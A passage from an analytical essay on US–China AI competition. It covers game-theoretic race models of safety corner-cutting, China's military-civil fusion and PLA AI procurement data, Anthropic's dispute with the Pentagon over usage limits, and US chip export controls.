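Their historical cases are suggestive, though none is a clean test. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments thought a bomb was within reach. Secrecy and spending increased, and the United States went on to test the bomb even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which their own calculations had shown to be improbable. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness. But the United States had also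 entered the war by then, and its increased enmity towards Germany could also explain the change.

They also cite the missile gap as a case where hidden capabilities led a state to take more risk, and suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the United States mostly responded by ordering more missiles, as in Richardson's equations, and it kept building after it learned how small the Soviet force was.

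For military AI, decisiveness probably depends on the contest. If the armed forces are years behind the laboratories, as Scharre argues, a few months gained by skipping tests on a new model will rarely decide a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly doubt that a state would cut many corners on its next fighter jet or tank, even against a bitter rival, because losing that race would do it little harm. Superintelligence could be different if a short head start brought a decisive strategic advantage. Governments act on what they believe about the value of a lead, so exaggerated claims that victory is near could lead them to cut safety.

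### The loser's precautions matter too

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which fits armed forces badly because both the American and the Chinese armed forces will use AI whoever is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also let overall safety depend partly on the loser, and this raises the risk. Each state still loses as much speed by taking precautions but now provides only part of the protection, so it takes fewer of them. If both states contribute equally to safety, neither knows its own or its rival's capability, and µ and e are both 1, each state's safety drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk of disaster in a highly decisive race rises from 50 to 75 percent.

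Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that fear a disaster to different degrees. A state that fears one less cuts more corners on safety, and its rival then cuts more too, however much that rival fears a disaster. The researchers expect democracies to be more careful, by analogy with research on how such states try to limit casualties in war. No one knows whether this carries over to AI.

### How bad the rival's victory is, and who shares the prize

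Many of the high risk figures above assume e = 1, where a state considers its rival's success as bad as the disaster. If the disaster is a permanent loss of control over AI, this is an extreme view. Suppose a government values its own victory at 10, its rival's at −10 and a disaster at −90. The gap between its own victory and its rival's is then 20 points, compared with 100 between its own victory and disaster, so e is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. The average risk is still 19 percent if all capabilities are public and µ = 1, because the lead is smaller than 0.2 in about a third of races.

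The teams in the model also have no way to stay out of the race. Later models that let states pause, or in which the harm from a disaster exceeds the value of victory, differ on whether fear of disaster deters racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, harm that falls equally on all players cancels out and deters nobody.

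Enmity also depends on how much of the prize the winner keeps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a promise by the winning company to give a share τ of its profits to good causes. If companies value those causes as highly as their own profits, effective enmity falls from e to e(1 − τ). Giving away half the prize then has the same effect as halving enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and e = 1, it lowers the risk from 60 to 20 percent. If companies value the causes only half as much as their own profits, the risk falls to 40 percent. Companies gain most from such a promise when the race is most dangerous.

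Sharing is harder for states than for companies. A government can promise its rival access to medicines or cheap energy that AI makes possible, but it can hardly share military superiority over that rival. Promises to share are also least reliable when the winner gains the most. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with an enormous windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have even less to fear from breaking its word.

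Finally, the teams choose once and cannot respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies instead choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger is in a middle range, racing at full speed and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. Patience and faster safety research favour the slower equilibrium, though even very fast safety research doesn't rule out the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes, in its survey of such models, that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Not knowing each other's capabilities therefore makes it harder for rivals to cooperate, although it may make them more careful when they can't.

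### Whether an unsafe weapon is a bad weapon

All the results so far depend on safety slowing a team down. If it did not, no team would have a reason to cut it. If complete safety slowed a team by only half a point, the laggard would have to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and the leader could maintain a safety level of 2Δ/e. With a lead of 0.4 and e = 1, the risk would fall from 60 to 20 percent.

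Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, thinks armed forces have good reason to want safe weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, he said that unreliable or unsafe weapons "by definition don't work well", so the commanders and operators whose lives depend on them have a strong incentive to get them right. He was not very worried about a rogue American drone swarm, because armed forces tend to be conservative about weapons. Scharre largely agreed in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Armed forces often insist on equipment that is tougher than its commercial equivalent, even if it is heavier or harder to use, and he considered rigorous testing a strength in the long run.

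This is the best objection to the model, and it is probably right for many weapons. For example, a drone that cannot tell a tank from a tractor is useless to the army that launches it.

But testing takes time before a weapon enters service, and its benefits come later. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The Pentagon wanted an aircraft that worked, but without the skipped tests, the programme's managers did not know how much risk they were accepting. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly grants that armed forces want technology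 that works, but argues that safety tends to come second when they fear falling behind.

An incentive to field reliable weapons also does little good if commanders misjudge which weapons are reliable. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "hype periods" early in the life of a technology, when people think it works better than it does and are less likely to look for errors. A race puts new systems into service during this period. Later, people may still distrust a system that has improved. In the interview, Horowitz worried most about senior leaders who trust AI too much when it advises them on operations, since the training and procedures that discipline soldiers in the field don't necessarily apply to them.

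American policy also gives some reason to doubt that the incentive is strong enough. When Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to the legal publication Lawfare. He evidently thinks that safety and speed conflict, and he has chosen speed. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that dismantling safety rules does not make a country more secure, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that lax standards for military use of large AI models would damage American security. If these papers are right, Hegseth's choice will weaken the security he wants. Racing would then be a mistake even from a purely American point of view, but a government that doesn't believe this will still race.

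The objection also covers only some of the danger. A commander wants a weapon that hits its target and can check this on a test range, but those tests don't show whether the weapon might start a war. CNAS points out that an autonomous system in a tense border area could follow its programming exactly and still do something its commander would never have wanted, because nobody had foreseen the situation. For example, a patrol drone could pass every reliability test and still risk starting a war by correctly identifying a Chinese vessel and firing on it according to its rules.

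## How China's armed forces draw on civilian AI

Armed forces get much of their AI from companies and universities that mostly serve civilian customers, whereas the race models assume that each state is one team building one technology. China has made this reliance on civilian AI a state policy called military-civil fusion. The United States has no policy of that name, but the Pentagon buys from the same companies that sell chatbots to the public. When one industry serves both markets, a rival has trouble telling which work is military, and companies may not want to slow down even if their government does.

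### Where the policy came from

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, hoping to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), Hu Jintao introduced the name "military-civil fusion" in 2007, when he was China's president. The policy therefore began before Xi Jinping took power, although he is often wrongly credited with inventing it (CNAS, 2021).

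Xi gave military-civil fusion far more weight than earlier leaders had. He made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission, chaired by Xi, to direct it. Deng had wanted arms makers to help the civilian economy, and Xi put more emphasis on getting civilian industry to also help the armed forces. A Party meeting early in his rule called for strong private firms to enter military research, production and maintenance.

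Many bodies below the commission carry out the work. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish tenders and award contracts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees seven universities with close military ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. Central and provincial governments invest in companies. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, applied the policy to AI in a national development plan. The plan called for regular contact between universities, companies and arms makers, shared research facilities, and common military and civilian standards. Common standards let an army fit a civilian component into its equipment without redesigning either.

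Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, drew on several of these channels. Its founder, who started the company in 2016, had been a deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute and had helped design two Chinese fighter jets. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested large sums. Tengden then sold the PLA a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues count this among the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

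Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told a congressional commission that military-civil fusion was "a holistic approach to national development" (Weinstein, 2021). She was describing a policy much wider than an arms programme, and much of what it covers would exist in any country with a technology industry. Chinese officials have used the term less often in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues do not know why, but they think the goals are the same.

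### What 2,857 contract notices show

Chinese plans describe what leaders want, but not what the PLA buys. To study that, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, who also work at CSET, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for keywords, used large language models to sort the notices and extract the details, and checked a subset by hand. They counted as AI-related anything that supports AI-enabled or autonomous technology, including translation software, drones, logistics systems and virtual-reality training.

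The notices list 3,789 bidders and 1,560 winners. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, then looked up the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. The table covers these 338 organisations, and its counts of state-owned enterprises and their contracts are calculated from the study's other figures.

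| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total known value | Average known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. They tend to be small and young. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. But 11 of the 15 largest winners overall were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts.

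The pattern among universities is similar. The Seven Sons won 114 contracts and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, together almost half of the contracts that went to research institutions. Civilian universities won most of the rest. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates false targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles make sense of their surroundings. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their defence links, had rated the university a low risk. Eight of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts were not on the institute's list.

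These figures leave out secret contracts, which may differ from the public ones. A company also counts as nontraditional if it does not report state ownership, and McFaul and colleagues accept that many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. iFlytek Digital, for example, belonged until 2021 to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. iFlytek executives were the main beneficiaries of the group that took it over.

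The researchers challenge the notion that state-owned enterprises face little competition, but the win rates they cite are weaker evidence than they appear. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, the same share as research institutions and close to the 63 percent for state-owned enterprises. These figures cover only organisations that won at least twice, so they leave out companies that bid but never won. Each notice also lists only the three most competitive bids.

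### Whether fusion works as well as American officials said

During Donald Trump's first administration, the vice president, the secretary of state and many other officials made speeches about military-civil fusion and used it to justify a broad range of policies. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, challenged several of the beliefs behind this campaign. In an accompanying article for Defense One (2021), they wrote that Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the armed forces. But they also called the administration's messaging "oft-hyperbolic", giving the example of TikTok. The administration tried to ban the video app partly as an "active" participant in fusion, although it could produce little evidence of harm to national security.

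The contract notices partly support this scepticism. The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million over two years. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so these contracts make up roughly a tenth of one percent of its military spending, although including the secret contracts might raise that share. State firms still win the largest contracts, and McFaul and colleagues call Beijing's attempts to bring competition into the defence industry a mixed success. They also say it is unclear whether fusion caused the rise of the new suppliers. China's technology industry grew enormously in the same years, and some of these companies might have sold to the PLA without the policy.

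However, several hundred newcomers now repeatedly win Chinese military contracts, which used to go overwhelmingly to state firms and were often closed to outsiders. Procurement is also growing. The PLA published 1,249 AI-related notices from May to December 2024, up 20 percent from 1,039 in the same months of 2023. Kania (2023) herself told the same congressional commission, in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States, and listed AI among the fields where it might matter most.

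In *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA wants AI in all domains of warfare, including systems that advise commanders and software that combines data from many sensors. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises a related article by the same researchers, also lists drone swarms, deepfake tools and ship tracking.

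A request shows that an officer wanted something, but not that anyone delivered it or that it worked. The same is largely true of a contract award. The 2026 study also comes from the same research centre and covers the same two years as the 2025 one, so it is not an independent check. Together the studies make a good case that private firms and civilian universities have become regular suppliers of smaller AI products to the PLA, but it is still unproven that fusion has made the PLA better at fighting.

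### The Pentagon and the AI laboratories

The Pentagon also relies on civilian AI. In July 2025 it awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*, an article by the news outlet AFN. Anthropic's contract alone was worth up to $200 million over two years, about twice the known value of all the contracts that the 243 Chinese nontraditional vendors won in two years. The comparison is rough, because $200 million was a ceiling and the Chinese figure leaves out secret work, but it is a reason not to treat fusion as unique to China.

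Anthropic's contract led to an unusually public dispute with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

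Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work.

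The Pentagon had a serious argument. Elected leaders and their appointees answer for how the country fights, and a company that can decide which lawful missions its software will support has some power over that. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, made the practical case in a television interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes. He said the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers, so software they are not allowed to use to develop weapons is a supply chain risk. However, Michael described wider limits than the two in the court's account, including one on managing a battlefield.

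Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. In August the California court found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. It also held that the law in question concerns sabotage by an adversary, which did not describe Anthropic. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a second designation, made under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers any person who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, even if the motive is good. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

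The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work and that of its contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree, because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a company can say no

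An American company can refuse the armed forces in public, sue them, and win at least part of the case, but no Chinese AI company is publicly known to have done anything similar. Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and the courts answer to the Communist Party.

The contrast with the United States is real but smaller in practice than it sounds. Many Chinese suppliers do not need to be forced to work with the military. Nearly 3,800 organisations bid for the contracts in the CSET sample. McFaul and colleagues point to ordinary commercial motives, since military sales can bring higher margins than civilian ones and registered suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation. A company that does not want the work can presumably decline to bid. In the United States, Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and the company says that the Pentagon's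 designation of it as a security risk has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

A company's refusal also does little to restrain a government that has other suppliers. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites.

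The company's right to sue also puts the government's demands on the public record. Anyone in Beijing can now read that the Pentagon insisted on removing a ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

### Civilian progress looks like military progress

The same speech-recognition model can transcribe customer calls or intercepted radio traffic. When Chinese speech recognition improves, American analysts cannot tell how much of the improvement will reach the PLA, and military-civil fusion gives them reason to assume that all of it will. Chinese analysts have similar reasons to count every new American model as a military gain. When the Pentagon signed its contracts with the four laboratories, its chief AI officer, Doug Matty, said that adopting AI maintains a strategic advantage over adversaries.

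CIA analysts made this kind of mistake during the missile gap, when they inferred from the capacity of Soviet factories that the Soviet Union had missiles it had not built.

Richardson's equations illustrate how arms grow when both sides make this mistake. In the earlier example, with a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 1, two identical states each settle at 2 units of arms. Suppose each now also counts c units of the other's civilian technology as arms. Their stocks stop changing when 0.5(x + c) − x + 1 = 0, which gives x = 2 + c. If c is 3, both states settle at 5 units. Each one-unit increase in c adds a unit of real arms on each side, and c keeps rising as long as the civilian industry grows.

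Some suspicion is reasonable because Chinese companies have secretly passed technology to the armed forces, so an analyst who set c at zero would also be wrong. But if Scharre is right that the American armed forces use AI that is five to ten years behind the frontier, a model released today is a poor measure of what an army can do with AI this year. Nobody outside the PLA knows how far behind the frontier its own AI is.

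### Military limits become hard to check

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked because each government could count the other's launch sites and radars by satellite. A limit on military AI would have to cover suppliers as well as bases. In China, that would include at least the 1,560 organisations that won a public AI contract in 2023 and 2024, many of them small and some of them university departments. In the United States, it would include the AI laboratories and the contractors that build on their models. Neither government is likely to welcome a rival's inspectors into its most valuable companies, because the inspectors could learn commercial and military secrets.

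Foreign inspectors at an AI company's offices might not be able to tell whether a military customer is keeping to a limit, because the company itself may not know. According to the California court, Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual. The company had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The version of Claude for national security users did record risk scores for what people typed, but Anthropic had no access to those scores.

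A limit trained into the model would be easier to test, because an inspector could give the model forbidden tasks and see whether it refused. But the PLA or the Pentagon could switch to another model after the inspector left. And the appeals court in Washington treated this kind of training as grounds for excluding a supplier, so American companies that want military work now have a reason to avoid it.

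CSET could count PLA contracts from Washington, without any inspection, only because the PLA publishes notices of them. These notices are useful for estimating trends, but a government that wanted to break an agreement would leave the forbidden purchases out.

### Restrictions on the military reach the whole economy

The United States has tried for years to keep its technology away from the PLA without cutting off the rest of China. Military-civil fusion makes this much harder. The US government has sanctioned many of the old state arms makers, but the great majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the CSET sample face no American sanctions. To keep technology from them, it would have to either investigate hundreds of small companies whose owners are hard to trace or restrict whole sectors.

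Restricting whole sectors is simpler than targeting individual companies. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick said there was momentum toward "the sledgehammer approach because it's easy". American controls on advanced chips are the largest example. Universities are also under pressure to cut ties with Chinese institutions. After a House committee reported in September 2024 on such institutions' links to the defence industry, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended one with Tsinghua.

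Measures like these affect students, chatbot companies and hospitals as well as soldiers, so Chinese leaders can present them as an attempt to keep the country poor. If the leaders and the public believe this, an American victory looks worse to them, and enmity rises. Nobody has measured the effect, and rivalry over Taiwan or trade might matter more.

Restrictions may still be worthwhile if they slow the PLA enough. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety can be no higher than its lead divided by enmity, Δ/e, so a restriction makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. In a hypothetical case where a restriction increases the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but also raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.625, and the probability of disaster rises from 20 to 37.5 percent. If enmity had risen only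 to 0.55, safety would have increased to 0.91.

The precision of a measure therefore matters more than its severity. Stopping a drone factory from buying a guidance component widens the US military lead and gives most Chinese people little reason to care. Banning a video app does little for that lead and gives many more people a reason to care. Military-civil fusion pushes Washington toward broad measures because it makes the targets of narrow ones harder to identify, but McFaul and colleagues show that someone who reads the notices can still identify many of the suppliers.

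### Companies keep racing when armies slow down

If both armed forces waited for better testing before buying more AI, laboratories would still build more capable models, because most of their customers are civilians. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a partial test of this. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company in March 2026, but Anthropic still had a new model, Mythos, that was particularly good at finding weaknesses in software. By August the government was discussing how to work with the company on it. In November Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to an interviewer's question in a broadcast quoted by Freedom Bunker. Its old Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about one ten-thousandth of that valuation.

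Military customers have some influence. A Pentagon ban can scare away contractors and other buyers, and Anthropic based its estimate of billions in losses on this effect. In China, a new drone company with few civilian customers may depend on the PLA. But neither military buys enough from the industry to determine how fast it develops.

How much a military pause would reduce the danger depends on the kind of race. An army that stops fielding autonomous weapons avoids the accidents they might cause, even if civilian laboratories keep developing AI. In a race for general-purpose AI or superintelligence, a military pause would leave most of the danger in place. The pause would also be fragile, because each army would know that its rival could adapt a much better civilian model for military use soon after the pause ended.

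### Whether shared technology makes both sides safer

A more hopeful view is that an industry serving both the American and Chinese markets restrains the race. Armies that depend on civilian technology can also use civilian safety research, which scientists often publish openly. American and Chinese companies both want reliable products, and both would lose customers and property in a war.

Some evidence supports the part about safety research. The PLA pays for testing as well as for weapons. Beijing Jiaotong University, a civilian institution, won a contract to develop software for analysing uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and to build an environment for verifying it. The false targets that Tsinghua is to generate could show when a drone's targeting fails. In the United States, the military version of Claude kept some of the protections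 Anthropic had developed for its commercial models.

Published research that reduced how much precautions slow development would lower the risk of disaster, as in the race models. Both sides would benefit without having to reach an agreement or trust each other.

Better testing also makes a drone a better weapon, so commanders may send it on missions they would not have risked before. Economists call this risk compensation. People respond to a safety improvement by using more dangerous versions of a technology, which cancels part or all of the gain. Civilian methods also address civilian failures, not the danger that a reliable weapon starts a war.

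The commercial motive is too weak to support the argument. A company that sells the PLA a targeting module for $170,000 would bear only a tiny share of the losses from a war, so the sale matters more to it than a slight change in the chance of one. Large companies have more to lose, and Anthropic did give up business over uses it considered unsafe, but others were free to ignore its warning. When Amodei drew on the company's training and testing to explain to the Pentagon how Claude could fail, Hegseth replied that he had many other vendors to choose from.

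## Chip export controls and the danger of a rival kept behind

The United States' broadest step to keep China behind in AI has been to restrict its access to advanced chips. Developers train large models on thousands of specialised processors, and an American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best ones. The controls may lengthen the American lead, but a rival that is behind may take risks that an equal would not, and any disaster that followed would harm the leader too.

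### Four years of chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS justified the rules on the grounds that China could use these items to modernise its armed forces. The rules also covered civilian buyers because of China's policy of military-civil fusion.

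BIS tightened the rules in 2023. The 2022 version had limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so a manufacturer could comply by slowing that connection. The new version instead limited computing power relative to chip size. It also covered more chipmaking equipment and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China.

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of controls on chip sales to much of the world. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the controls would help keep the technology from foreign adversaries. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called them "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them.

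US policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it let them resume that summer. Late in the year President Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, though not Nvidia's best. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* reports that some in Washington objected that the H200 could strengthen Chinese AI.

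These rules governed where chips went and who owned them, but did not stop a Chinese company from renting time on someone else's chips in a country such as Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

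On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than the tens of thousands that companies use to train a leading model. The rule also covers chips already installed in a data centre if their use changes, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the United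 Arab Emirates.

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban rented computing outright. How much the rule slows Chinese developers will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

### Smuggled chips and copied models

Some chips reach China illegally, but nobody knows how many. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have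 held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, made a larger claim on social media in November 2026. He wrote that four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These chips are better than the H200, and American companies may not sell them to China. Singh reports the claim without independent confirmation. Even if it is true, the developers might have rented the chips abroad.

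Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips through public tenders. Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, bought six A100 chips in May 2023 to train a model. Six chips are far too few to train a large language model, but they could be enough for a program that recognises ships in photographs. Although the stated reason for export controls was military, they are therefore better suited to slowing large civilian laboratories than to stopping a military one with a narrow task.

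Chinese companies can also learn from American models without owning the chips that trained them. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper one on the answers. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the alleged activity involved billions of tokens, or pieces of text, across millions of exchanges. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. They also said distillation had narrowed the gap with American models and saved the companies computing power, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

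China's Commerce Ministry answered that the charge had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, as The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) recounts. Both governments could be partly right, since the practice is common but the Chinese companies may still have broken the models' terms of use. The agencies' figures measure how much text the companies collected, not how much it improved their models. A few billion tokens are a small fraction of what a large model trains on, though well-chosen answers from a better model can teach it a lot.

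### China's response

Beijing wants to replace American chips with Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips. He thought China's chips were probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

China may still need American chips even though its orders are weak. Beijing may be accepting worse chips for now so that its own manufacturers have customers, in which case the controls are helping to create a Chinese industry that Washington will have no way to cut off. Or Chinese developers may already be renting or smuggling better chips than the H200. If so, the controls aren't fully keeping advanced chips from them.

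In 2025, China imposed controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, magnets and missiles. It did so because of American tariffs, not the chip rules, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and the two governments were still negotiating over shipments in September 2026. The controls give Beijing a way to retaliate against any new American restriction. If Trump is right about why Lutnick hesitated over Megaspeed, the wish to preserve the trade truce has already weakened enforcement of chip controls.

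### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead vary widely, partly because people are comparing different things.

| Who | When | What they compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | 2025 | AI development in general | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models | About 8 months |
| Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face | August 2026 | Openly released models | None: China ahead |
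| Donald Trump | September 2026 | Not specified | At least 12 months, perhaps 18 |
| Scott Bessent | November 2026 | Chips | Probably many years |

Only one of these figures comes from a described test. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within the Commerce Department, tested a Chinese model on a suite of benchmarks and compared the result with the progress of American models over time. Its estimate of an eight-month gap applies to one publicly released model in one month. Delangue thought China was probably close behind in the most advanced models as well and might lead in them by the end of 2027, but his company distributes openly released models, so he has an incentive to think highly of them.

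Trump gave his figure while explaining why he did not want to share technology or slow down. He added that some people said two years. Bessent told an audience that month that China could "never get ahead" because its companies copy American models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Copying alone might keep a developer one step behind, but Chinese companies also do their own research.

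Companies on both sides also withhold models from release, so public tests can overstate or understate the gap between the two countries. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for withheld models by assuming that rivals see what a company has built only after a delay. The most careful estimate puts China close behind the United States in AI models, but China seems to be much further behind in chips.

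### A rival that can wait, learn or gamble

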